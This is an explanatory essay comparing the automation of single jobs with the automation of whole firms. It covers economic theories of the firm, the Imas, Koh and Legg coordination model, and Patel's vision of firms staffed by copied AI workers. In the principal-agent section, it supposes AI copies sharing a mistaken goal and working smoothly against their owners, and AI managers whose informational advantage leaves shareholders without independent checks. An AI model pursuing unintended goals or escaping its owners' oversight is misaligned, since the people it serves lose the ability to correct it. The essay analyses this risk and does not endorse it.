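# Automating a Whole Firm Versus Automating a Single Job

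## Tasks, jobs, firms and AI agents

Automating a job means having a machine do one person's work. Automating a firm takes more than automating every job in it, because a firm also has to decide what to make, divide the work, pass it along, check it, and keep everyone working toward the same end. AI models can now do many single tasks and some whole jobs. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how far that is from an automated firm, in which AI does all the work and management and people are at most owners or directors. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems that perform well alone can also coordinate well.

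The smallest unit in these arguments is the task, a piece of work with a definable output, such as drafting a contract clause. A job is a bundle of tasks that one worker does.

A software team at OpenAI illustrates what remains once AI can do the central job. In August 2025 three engineers began building a product under the rule that no person would write any of its code, as Lopopolo recounts in *Harness engineering* (2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding system, wrote all of it, including the tests, the documentation and the team's internal tools. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code, the team had grown to seven, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used it. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

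The engineers still decided which work came first, broke large goals into pieces that Codex could build, turned users' feedback into criteria for an acceptable result, and judged whether the result met them. As output grew, the engineers' capacity to check it became the bottleneck, so they passed most code review to AI as well and enabled Codex to run the application and read its logs. Codex tended to copy whatever patterns it found, good or bad, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up bad code. Later they wrote their standards down as rules and had Codex do the cleaning too. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know whether a codebase produced this way stays coherent over years.

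Suppose the seven engineers left to start a small software company around the product. They would have to find customers, set a price, choose between a feature that one large client wants and repairs that everyone else needs, and settle disputes when a salesperson promises something the developers think is a mistake. AI can help with all of these tasks and do some of them outright. But sales promises affect what the developers should build, and what they build affects what the salesperson can promise, so doing each task well doesn't guarantee that the company does well.

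### The task model

Economists' standard model of automation mostly leaves out this interdependence. In this task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), producing output requires a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation displaces labour by moving tasks from people to machines, while new tasks, in which people have the advantage, have the opposite effect. The outcome for workers depends on the balance between these two effects.

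*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a business divides 100 tasks between people and an AI system based only on their productivity and the cost of their time. A person has a productivity of 100 on every task, while the AI system has a productivity of 200 on fifty tasks and 10 on the rest. The AI system takes the first fifty once a person's time costs more than half as much as the AI's. People keep the other fifty until their time costs more than ten times as much as the AI's.

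In particular, it makes no difference who else works at the firm or how many people do. The usual version of the model assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every worker and machine doubles output. Imas and colleagues prove that under this condition firm boundaries do not affect efficiency, so merging two firms or splitting one in half would lose nothing. An automated firm would then be just a firm where AI does every task more cheaply, and there would be little reason to ask whether firms are harder to automate than jobs.

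The task model also ignores the order of tasks and their grouping into jobs, both of which affect which tasks are profitable to automate, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Grouping matters most when a firm cannot buy a job's tasks separately, which *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) calls task bundling. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cautions that the many published measures of which occupations are "exposed" to AI do not show whether a firm will hand over a task that AI could do, or whether anyone will lose a job. These gaps do not make the task model wrong about tasks, but it needs to be combined with a theory of the firm.

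### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist. The economics of his day described a world in which prices direct everything, so workers move to where their kind of work pays more. But inside a firm, Coase wrote, a workman changes departments "because he is ordered to do so."

His explanation is that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, in return for a wage. The employer can leave the details until later, which is valuable when nobody can say in advance exactly what the work will be. A software company that bought each bug fix from a different contractor would spend much of its time explaining each bug to someone new.

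According to Coase, one big firm doesn't do everything because management costs something too, and that cost tends to rise as a firm takes on more transactions. The transactions become more varied or more spread out, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

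Coase thought the telephone and the telegraph would make firms larger by making it cheaper to manage at a distance. He added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, so the effect on firms depends on which cost changes more. The same reasoning applies to AI. If AI makes supervision cheap, large firms gain, but if it makes finding suppliers and bargaining with them cheap, a company might do better to buy in nearly everything. Coase's theory does not predict which cost will fall faster.

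Becker and Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992, reprinted 1994), turned the limit on size into a simple piece of mathematics. Take a team of n people who share out a fixed range of tasks equally, so that each handles 1/n of the range. Output per member is then

B(n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialising and C is the coordination cost per member. B rises with n because people who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them. C rises as well. In a larger team each member gets a smaller share of the output and has more reason to shirk, there are more colleagues who can hold up the work to extract a better deal, and there are more chances for a message to mislead someone. The best team size is where one more member would add exactly as much to C as to B. Becker and Murphy's example is the paediatrician. A doctor who treated only one childhood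 disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to go from one specialist to the next. So most paediatricians stay general.

Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out identical and that specialists pull ahead by spending scarce time learning a narrow set of tasks. Copies of an AI model are already trained in both law and programming, for example, so dividing work among them should bring less of this benefit. Dividing work can still help, because ten copies working at once can finish sooner than one and a single model can work with only so much material at once. But an automated firm might need less division of labour than a human one, and if so it would have less to coordinate.

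When work must be divided, a hierarchy can reduce the resulting overhead. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, studies firms in which it is difficult to match each problem with somebody who can solve it. He finds that the natural arrangement is for production workers to handle the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists, whose time is then reserved for the rare, hard ones. Lopopolo's team arrived at a similar arrangement with Codex. From one prompt, Codex could reproduce a bug, fix it, test the fix and merge the change into the product, turning to a person only when the problem called for judgment. Such a hierarchy works only if the worker or agent at the bottom can tell which problems are beyond them.

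### When every step has to succeed

Coordination costs can make a firm do worse than its workers, and so can errors, which multiply. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the O-rings of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because the O-rings malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer noted that a company can likewise fail because of bad marketing, even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

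In Kremer's model each worker has a skill level q, which can stand for the probability of doing a task properly. If the product is worthless unless every task goes right, and if errors are independent of one another, then the chance of a good product is all the q's multiplied together. For a process of ten steps:

- at 99% reliability per step, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so about nine attempts in ten succeed;
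- at 90% reliability per step, 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so about one in three does.

On a test of single tasks, a worker who is right 90% of the time would score only nine points below one who is right 99% of the time, but over ten steps the difference reduces output by more than 60%. Extra workers don't make up for this, since Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. A firm that gets nine steps right every time but the tenth right only half the time still fails half the time.

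This is the most direct argument that a firm is much harder to automate than its tasks, but it depends heavily on the assumption that nobody catches mistakes. Suppose a check after each step finds and repairs half the errors. Reliability per step then rises from 90% to 95%, and the success rate of the whole process rises from 35% to about 60%. Kremer considers a version in which workers can spot defective items and avoid wasting further work on them. In that version, the most skilled workers end up at the late stages, where a mistake ruins the most value. How fast errors accumulate in an automated firm therefore depends on both how well AI does the work and how well it checks it, and the OpenAI engineers found that checking was the scarce resource.

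### Agents and teams of agents

An agent is an AI model, such as Codex, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools like a web browser or a code editor. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on one goal and can pass each other work or messages. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits the goal into tasks, gives them to other agents (its sub-agents) and combines the results. Delegation means giving another agent a task, with instructions and a way to judge the result. A handoff is the point at which work changes hands.

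Handoffs can easily go wrong because an agent works from its context, the text and data available to it at the time. Lopopolo's team learned that Codex could not use a design decision the engineers had reached in a chat thread until someone wrote it into the project's files. Sub-agents have the same problem when an orchestrator leaves a similar detail out of its instructions.

This is why researchers distinguish an agent's competence, which is how well it does tasks by itself, from its coordination ability, which is how well it works with others. Tests of single agents don't separate the two. Coordination ability determines whether output per worker rises or falls as a firm grows.

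In July 2024, OpenAI gave its staff a scale of five levels of progress toward artificial general intelligence, as Axios reported in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), citing a document reproduced by Bloomberg. The levels run from chatbots through "reasoners", agents and "innovators" to "organizations", which the document defines as AI that can do the work of an organisation. The scale places running an organisation above both acting independently and helping to invent things. Each definition is one line long, and the document gives no argument for the order in those definitions. They also leave open whether the top level would be one very capable model or many cooperating ones. OpenAI soon began recruiting for a multi-agent research team, according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*, and the researcher Noam Brown presented the team mainly as a way to get better reasoning.

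### Four views

Writers on the automated firm give four main answers to the question of what stands in its way.

- Imas and colleagues hold that AI models are already competent at many tasks but still poor at working together, so that large automated firms have to wait for better coordination.
- Others expect automated firms to come easily once AI workers are good enough, because a firm can copy such workers along with everything they know and so avoid much of what makes human organisations slow.
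- Demirer and colleagues stand for a third group, who think that firms will automate by regrouping tasks, giving AI longer stretches of connected work so that fewer handoffs remain.
- And some place the obstacle among people, who have to agree on what the firm should do and on who has the authority to decide it, however capable the AI becomes.

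## The view that coordination is the missing ability

Most tests of AI compare one model with one person. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think this is the wrong comparison because organisations compete in markets. A model might beat the average person at both coding and writing and still lose to a firm in which good coders work with good writers. Even a model that beats every person at every task might be unable to run a firm of more than a few copies of itself. They think weak coordination would also explain how AI can match experts on so many tests while employment and the structure of most industries have barely changed.

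To make the argument precise, they built a model in which people and AI copies sort themselves into competing firms. A firm's output depends on the number of its members, their competence and their ability to coordinate. They present the results as scenarios that follow from their assumptions and warn against reading them as forecasts.

### How coordination sets the size of a firm

Take a firm of m workers, who can be people, AI copies or a mixture. In the main example, output per worker is

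F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m)

where F is the firm's total output. The terms on the right are:

- L, the firm's competence, which depends on the members' task skills and is the same at any size;
- e^(φm/(1+m)), the gain from dividing work, which rises fast in a small firm and then levels off (φ sets how large it can get, and the example uses φ = 7/4, which caps it at about 5.75);
- (1+m)^y, what workers gain by building on one another's output, where y is the average coordination ability in the firm;
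- 1/(1+m), the loss from splitting attention among more colleagues.

The product of the last two terms is (1+m)^(y−1), which shrinks as the firm grows whenever y is below 1. If y is 0.75 and the firm goes from six workers to twelve, the gain from dividing work rises 12%, but this product falls 14%, so output per worker goes down.

The best size is where these two effects balance. Taking the logarithm of the formula and setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives

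φ/(1+m)² = (1 − y)/(1+m)

The left side is the proportional gain from dividing work a little further, and the right side is the extra coordination loss. Multiplying both sides by (1+m)² and rearranging gives the best size:

m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

This is Becker and Murphy's trade-off with a specific curve for each side. Competence at tasks multiplies output by the same factor at every firm size, so improving it makes a firm more productive but not larger, while better coordination makes the firm larger.

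| Average coordination (y) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.78 | about 7 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 |
| exactly 1 | none: larger is always better | approaches 5.75 |
| above 1 | none: larger is always better | grows without limit |

Between 0.75 and 0.97, the best firm size increases almost tenfold, but output per worker rises only about 80%. Below 1, then, coordination increases the size of firms much more than their productivity.

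In the formula, the limit that Coase described disappears above 1. Each new worker adds more to colleagues' output than divided attention takes away, so a firm of a million copies produces more per copy than a firm of a thousand. Imas and colleagues call AI past this point supercooperative, and they see no reason in principle why AI should stay below it. People have limited attention, know things they cannot put into words, and have their own careers to look after, whereas copies of one model could give each other complete working files and pursue a single objective. Whether they will is an empirical question, and in the experiments cited in the paper, current AI falls well short of 1.

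### An economy of fourteen people

The example starts without AI, with six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the reverse scores. All twelve have a coordination ability of 0.75. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, 2/(1/coding + 1/writing). This is low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8.

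Six coders who form a firm produce 5.0 units each, against 3.6 if each works alone. If three of them swap places with three writers, the team's two average scores both become 5, its competence rises to 5, and output rises to 13.8 units per person. Each unit sells for 0.30, where 1 is the cost of running one AI copy, so a coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13 even though nobody has become better at coding. Imas and colleagues call this effect mosaic intelligence.

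The economy also includes two coordinators. Each scores 1 at coding and 1 at writing, the worst result of anyone tested alone, but has a coordination ability of 0.97. Working alone, a coordinator would earn 0.70. When one joins a team of three coders and three writers, the team's competence drops from 5 to 4.4 and its average coordination rises from 0.75 to 0.78. The gain in coordination outweighs the loss in competence, so total output rises from about 83 to 91. Coordinators earn 2.41 as a result. By the same formulas, someone with equally weak task skills and an ordinary coordination ability of 0.75 would be worth about 0.63 to that team, so roughly three-quarters of a coordinator's pay is for coordination.

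Real people are less lopsided than these coders and writers, but the example may still hold. The same researchers tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). Pairs matched for complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. In the fourteen-person economy, the gap in competence between complementary and random pairs of specialists is about 41%. The report also says that a person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, which is surprising because psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

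### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then add AI, which firms can copy without limit at a cost of 1 per copy. There are now two markets. Buyers in the large market will take any quantity at a price of up to 0.30, while buyers in the niche market want at most 200 units in total. People who choose to work in neither get 0.25, their outside option.

They distinguish four kinds of AI by whether it beats every person at every task and whether its coordination exceeds 1:

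- Minimal AGI at least matches the average person, tested alone, in competence and coordination, but does neither of these things.
- Supercompetent AI beats everyone at every task but does not coordinate above 1.
- Supercooperative AI coordinates above 1 without beating the best people at every task.
- Artificial superintelligence does both, and also coordinates better than any person.

| | AI task skill | AI coordination | Best size of an all-AI firm | Specialists working (wage) | Coordinators working (wage) |
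|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 12 (4.15) | 2 (2.41) |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 12 (2.90) | 2 (1.30) |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 12 (0.39) | 2 (0.48) |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | no limit | 12 (0.41) | about 1 (0.25) |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | no limit | 12 (0.27) | 0 |

With minimal AGI, nobody loses a job. A balanced human team produces almost three times as much per worker as a firm of seven AI copies. But AI firms can make output for about 0.20 a unit and there can be any number of them, so the price in the large market falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Specialists' high pay depended on there being only twelve of them, and their wages fall by 30%, while coordinators' wages fall by 46%.

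Supercompetent AI produces about 35 units per copy, yet its firms still have only seven members. Specialists can no longer compete in the large market and move to the niche, where they form two teams of six. Coordinators go to work in AI firms. A coordinator's work on tasks is worth 0.08 of a copy. She is also better at coordination than a copy, at 0.97 against 0.78, which adds another 0.39 of a copy because it makes the copies around her more productive. Coordinators, who came last on the solo tests, therefore now earn the most, although this is a fifth of what they earned before AI.

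Supercooperative AI is no better at tasks than the average person, but one giant AI firm takes over the large market because its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows. The niche market is too small for a firm to grow that way, and all the specialists keep working there. About half of the coordinators lose their jobs, since AI is now the better coordinator. In another of the paper's numerical examples, the giant firm later shrinks because further improvements let fewer AI copies make everything buyers want.

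Superintelligent AI also supplies the large market through one giant firm, and both coordinators are out of work. The specialists still have jobs in the niche, but this is the most fragile result in the table. Their wage is 0.27 and their outside option is 0.25, so a slightly better alternative would probably lead them to leave. Cheaper compute would have much the same effect, because people's wages and alternatives matter only relative to the cost of a copy. Imas and colleagues say that the scenario describes an AI around the threshold of superintelligence and that they do not consider what happens to employment if it improves further.

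### Gradual and sudden job losses

Each of the four cases describes a single point in time. To follow people losing their jobs as AI improves, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of an AI copy, and trace two paths.

Along one of them, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. In the niche market, specialists and AI work together in one firm, which survives throughout but gradually replaces its specialists. It employs the equivalent of 4.6 specialists at a skill of 3, 2.4 at 3.15, and none near 3.30.

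Along the other path, AI skill stays at 4 and coordination rises from 0.80. By the time coordination approaches 0.85, all twelve specialists work in firms without AI. Their teams are more competent, 5 against 4, but AI firms can be larger, with about eleven members against six. At a coordination of 0.852, the AI firms' larger size offsets their lower skill, and the two kinds of firm have the same unit cost. Just past that point, AI firms undercut the human ones, and specialist employment falls from twelve to zero. Testing a single AI would reveal nothing unusual, and the only warning in wages would be a mild fall from 1.14 to 1 along the way.

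This collapse happens well before AI coordination reaches 1. AI firms of ordinary size can put every human firm out of business without the supercooperation that a giant AI firm needs.

Whether automation is gradual or sudden depends on whether people and AI do better in the same firm. If their task skills complement each other, a mixed firm outperforms both an all-human and an all-AI one, and firms adjust the mixture as AI improves. A gap in coordination ability discourages mixing, because a large firm loses a lot when poor coordinators join it. People and AI then work in separate firms, and the human firms survive until they cost too much. Imas and colleagues prove versions of both results for an economy with one type of human worker, under conditions that include firms being able to reach their best size. They also show that an economy can move from the gradual case to the sudden one as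 AI coordination improves, so a slow decline in human employment would not rule out an abrupt end.

### What holds beyond the example

The functional form in the example is, in the paper's words, "a little 'ad hoc'". It gives a 2.4-fold gain from dividing work even to someone working alone, who has nobody to share the work with. The general model drops the formula and assumes less about how output depends on a firm's size and members.

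There is still a threshold for giant firms after this change. Suppose that, once an AI firm is very large, its output grows in proportion to its size raised to some power. If the power is below 1, each firm's share of the market goes to zero as the market expands. If it is above 1, almost all output comes from firms as large as the market. The result doesn't depend on a particular formula for competence or for the gains from dividing work, but it does require an enormous market. Just above the threshold, the advantage of size is small. With a power of 1.05, doubling output raises costs by about 94%, and a firm that makes a thousand times as much as its rival has a unit cost about 28% lower. Regulation, limits on computing capacity or competition among AI providers could outweigh that advantage, and Imas and colleagues say such obstacles would probably prevent one giant firm from taking over.

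Another general result is that a firm whose output depends on its members' average abilities will pay a person the cost of one AI copy, plus an amount for each ability in which the person beats the AI, minus an amount for each in which the AI is better. These amounts depend on the firm, and coordination is worth more in a larger one. A coordinator's pay can therefore rise while AI is making firms larger, then fall once AI coordinates well enough itself.

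Better AI also never reduces total surplus, which is the value of output to buyers minus the cost of compute and of people's time. Everyone's wages could still fall even if total surplus doesn't.

The claim that competence does not affect the best firm size is weaker. It depends on assuming that better task skills raise output by the same proportion in small and large firms, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Kremer's theory suggests instead that when work passes through many agents, one that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for its colleagues to find, so longer chains of work become worthwhile. Some of what looks like poor coordination may be unreliable work. If so, ordinary progress on tasks would fix part of the problem.

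The sizes, wages and thresholds depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and so do the coordinators' rise above the specialists and the specialists' survival alongside superintelligence. With other numbers in the general model, human firms vanish when AI becomes supercooperative. In calculating the example, Imas and colleagues checked the gradual path at only four points and did not prove that markets of finite size approach the outcomes they report for an unlimited one.

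### Weak points in the argument

Averaging coordination over the firm into a single number is convenient but undervalues good managers. In the example, a good coordinator's advantage in coordination is worth about 0.4 of a copy's output in an AI firm of seven and, by the same formula, about 1.3 copies' output in a firm of a thousand. A good head of a thousand-person division is surely worth more than that, because she decides what the other 999 people do.

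Imas and colleagues also leave internal hierarchy out of their model, although in a hierarchy like Garicano's, most workers would not have to deal with each other at all. A hundred AI copies, for example, could work in teams of seven under an orchestrator. In the model, a better structure could appear only as a higher coordination score, even though the agents had not changed.

Some researchers are trying to improve the structure directly. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial marketplace in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually take on specialised roles. The researchers think better rules, as well as better models, can make a group of agents more capable. If so, the coordination threshold depends partly on how people set up the firm, and a company might cross it without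 a new model.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also see a prospect of centralised control, but they start from the idea that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. They argue that powerful AI makes central control easier by writing down what only those people used to know and by processing far more information. That would loosen two of the limits that keep human firms small, attention and unspoken knowledge, but it would not make anyone more cooperative or remove conflicting aims.

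A more damaging objection, at least to the reassuring part of the story, is that the model has only one type of AI, which nothing in the economics requires. Human teams beat minimal AGI because their members differ from one another, unlike copies of a single AI. But a firm could rent several models, or train one model into several specialists. Suppose it could run an AI coder scoring 9 and 1 and an AI writer scoring 1 and 9, each with a coordination of 0.75. Tested alone, each would have a competence of 1.8, barely above minimal AGI's 1.69. Together they would do exactly what the human specialists do, and a specialist's wage would drop to 1, the cost of a copy, instead of stopping at 2.90.

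The model assumes that every active firm breaks even and that an outsider can propose to replace the entire industry if everyone would be at least as well off. Under these assumptions, a giant AI firm cannot use its dominance to charge more. A real dominant firm might do so, and the model can't be used to estimate how much buyers would lose.

### The evidence so far

Most of the evidence for weak coordination comes from experiments with teams of agents. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. If those values are used as the coordination score in the example's formula, the best all-AI firm has between two and five copies. This result is best read as a warning about the formula, since nobody has estimated φ.

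The evidence from actual companies is harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues note that new companies built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time, which fits their prediction of smaller firms. But a firm's size in their model includes its AI copies, so a start-up with six people and two hundred agents would count as small in the employment data but large in the model. Imas and colleagues recommend that surveys record spending on compute alongside payroll, which would show whether these companies are also small by the model's measure.

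Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. In the example, wages fall first because specialists start out earning more than sixteen times their outside option, so their pay can fall a long way before anyone leaves. But real employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay, and the figures that Imas and colleagues cite don't appear to show wages moving first. Among junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, employment is down by 7.7% to 19% and starting wages are down by 4.2%.

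Executives describe something close to the model's small, productive firms inside their own companies. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports hearing from a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the company as a whole has not. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that coordination is scarce. However, the friction Mollick describes is between people, as tiny teams do work that used to belong to the legal, marketing and sales departments. AI copies that worked together perfectly would not end those disputes unless the company no longer had such departments.

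A more direct test of the theory, proposed by Imas and colleagues, is to give a job to more and more identical copies of a model, with the compute per copy held fixed, and measure how output grows. Repeating the test for each new generation of models would show whether the power is moving toward 1, and whether it rises along with ordinary task skill or needs separate progress.

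## The view that copyable AI workers make automated firms easy

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a firm of copied AI workers would be able to coordinate almost automatically, whereas Imas and colleagues treat coordination as an ability that AI still has to acquire. Patel, a technology podcast host, developed the essay with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He presents it as speculation and is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

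Patel starts from AI that can do basically anything a person can do. That includes working with colleagues, so he already assumes much of what Imas and colleagues doubt. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also thinks the strength of the model matters most, but Patel goes further and describes the company that would result. He thinks even people who expect human-level AI soon tend to imagine a very smart assistant for everyone, and so miss the advantages that AI workers would have as a group.

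### Copying workers, teams and managers

Hiring and training limit how fast a firm can grow today. An automated firm could train one excellent AI engineer and then run as many copies as it had computers for. Patel imagines Google with a million software engineers, each with the skills and judgment of Jeff Dean, one of its best-known engineers. Since the firm would pay for the training only once, it could afford to teach the copies far more than it would teach any human employee, including the details of every system it runs. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once.

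Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so the company has about 30,000 middle managers. Patel would replace them with copies of an AI chief executive, which would set each product's strategy, review every change to the code and handle all negotiations.

Patel expects the firm to spend heavily on its most important decisions. An AI worker costs only the compute it uses, so the expensive roles would be those where more thinking keeps improving the results. He suggests Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on running its central AI, which could simulate how competition regulators would respond to an acquisition and then evaluate a thousand alternatives. The argument is plausible for decisions that depend on working through known facts, but weaker for strategy, where the facts are often missing. A simulation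 of a regulator is only as good as its assumptions, and repeated runs do not improve those assumptions.

Copies also make the same mistakes, a drawback that Patel does not discuss. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that when many firms and departments use the same agent, its errors may not average out. Shared errors also make it harder for one copy to check another. Take again a ten-step process in which each step goes right 90% of the time, and suppose an independent checker catches nine errors in ten. Reliability per step rises to 99%, and about 90% of attempts succeed. If the checker is instead a copy of the worker, and half of the errors come from blind spots they share, it catches only 45% of the errors. Reliability per step is then 94.5%, and about 57% of attempts succeed. A firm could use a different model for checking, but then its workers would no longer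 all be identical copies.

### Merging what the copies learn

A human chief executive learns about the company through filtered reports and meetings. Patel's central AI would learn from everything its copies saw, including every customer conversation and engineering decision. The copies could share this through written summaries, through the internal representations a model computes before it produces words, or through direct changes to the central model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Patel writes that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The central AI would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned.

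This is a claim about communication, and it could hold even if the copies had conflicting aims. It assumes that AI can transfer knowledge easily and that the recipient can take it in. Copies start out identical, but after a week of work they have read different things, and what one has learned does not automatically reach the others. A million agents each writing a million words a day would produce a trillion words a day. No current model could hold that much in its context, so the central AI would need either summaries or constant retraining. Summaries leave things out, which is what Patel dislikes about the reports human executives get. Constant retraining would have to add the firm's new experience without damaging what the model already knew, and Patel takes for granted that this will work.

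Specialisation also conflicts somewhat with perfect communication. Patel expects many of the copies to be smaller models trained for particular jobs. Two models with the same weights may be able to use each other's internal representations directly, but a specialist with different weights would probably need a translation. In a footnote, he considers keeping messages in discrete tokens, the word-like units that language models produce, because compressing a thought can force an agent to work out what matters.

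AI still seems likely to remove a large part of the communication problem that human firms have. An agent can leave behind a complete record of its work, whereas an employee who resigns takes most of what she knows with her. But nearly perfect communication would depend on further advances, which Patel assumes will happen.

### Whose interests the copies serve

Patel also claims that AI workers escape conflicts of interest. People don't always do what the owner or manager they act for wants, which economists call the principal-agent problem. A salesperson may promise too much to earn a commission, for example, and a manager may hire people she doesn't need because a larger department looks more important. In the firm Patel describes, this problem disappears because every copy of the AI chief executive cares about the company's profits and has the judgment to pursue them.

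For this to work, the copies all need to pursue the owners' goal. Having the same weights makes a shared goal more likely, but instructions matter too. If one copy has to maximise sales and another has to minimise legal risk, they will disagree for much the same reasons as a human sales director and a human lawyer. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents toward narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, which could recreate departmental rivalries inside an automated firm.

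Giving the copies the owners' goal is harder. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI system to writing a contract. Nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every situation, so an agent may be very good at pursuing a goal the designer didn't intend. Copies that all shared a mistaken goal would cooperate smoothly and still work against the firm. It takes experiments to find out how often real agents do this.

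Patel concedes part of this. He expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and management to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The harmony he claims for the inside of the firm then doesn't help the owners much, since they would have to trust that the AIs' shared goal is also theirs. In a human company, an accountant who sees fraud may report it. If every accountant is a copy of the chief executive, the owners may lose that protection.

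### Firms that can reproduce

The last advantage in the essay is that successful firms could copy themselves. Patel draws on Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which discusses why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Evolution requires things that vary, are selected and replicate. Companies vary a great deal in efficiency, and bad ones tend to go bankrupt, but companies cannot replicate. A bacterium's clone is almost identical to the original, whereas a company's new division may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful, because those qualities depended on particular people. Branwen thinks this is why the average company seems little more efficient than one fifty years ago, apart from gains from new technology.

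An automated firm could copy its models, their instructions and its records. If an AI management team were unusually good at building hardware companies, investors could use copies of that team to start a hundred such companies in different industries. Because the new firms would inherit what made the old one good, selection among them could accumulate improvements over many generations.

Some things that make a firm successful would still be hard to copy, such as its customers' trust, its licences and its factories. The firm may also just have been lucky. But copying would make luck easier to detect, since an owner could run the same firm in many markets, or run two copies that differ in a single policy, and so get cleaner comparisons than human companies usually allow.

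Branwen also explains why even a well-planned firm needs a market. Whether a company goes bankrupt provides only about one bit of information on the millions of decisions it made. Companies therefore use faster internal measures, such as the number of daily users, to guide their decisions. These measures can be misleading, and profit and loss correct them only slowly. Branwen gives the example of agents that DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag in teams. Within a game, each agent learned from points for things like capturing flags. An agent could collect many points and still play badly with its team, so the researchers also selected among the population of 30 agents based on which ones won.

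Patel accepts that an automated firm would need the same kind of correction and that a firm that grew too large might lose touch with what customers want. He suggests that the firm could imitate a market by giving more money and compute to departments that perform well. That would help only if the firm could measure each department's performance, which is difficult for departments that sell nothing to outsiders.

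### Whether firms grow or break up

Patel concludes that firms will probably become much larger, because a company that can create any worker it needs has little reason to pay another company's markup. He doesn't think one firm will necessarily take over the entire economy, because firms would still need feedback from the market.

Hadfield and Koh likewise think that many limits on firm size come from being human, including most people's dislike of work. They add two reasons why AI might favour large firms. Agents produce training data as they work, and a firm can apply any improvement to all its copies. Skills learned in one industry may also carry over to another, making it cheaper to operate in both. In a model that Koh developed with two colleagues, a fall in the cost of running several lines of business can suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few conglomerates.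 This resembles the coordination threshold for giant firms in the model by Imas and colleagues, but here firms grow by adding lines of business. Hadfield and Koh present it only as a possibility that AI agents can coordinate and resolve incentive problems more efficiently than people.

These arguments mostly concern the cost of working inside a firm. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) look at the cost of using a market. AI agents may soon find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor suppliers very cheaply. Because an agent's time costs so little, it can negotiate with dozens of suppliers at once for months. A software company that would once have spent days explaining bugs to new contractors could leave that to an agent.

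Coase had already pointed out that an invention can reduce both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of arranging it with a supplier. Suppose these costs are $100 and $140 for a piece of work, with everything else equal. If AI halves both, they become $50 and $70, and the firm still does the work itself. If AI halves the internal cost but cuts the external one by three-quarters, they become $50 and $35. The firm should then buy the work from the supplier, so it shrinks even though its internal coordination costs have halved.

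Shahidi and colleagues expect large changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but do not predict whether firms will grow. They also describe how markets could become harder to use. Job applications that take little effort to produce may overwhelm employers, sellers may make prices more confusing to defeat shopping agents, and platforms may block outside agents or steer customers to their own.

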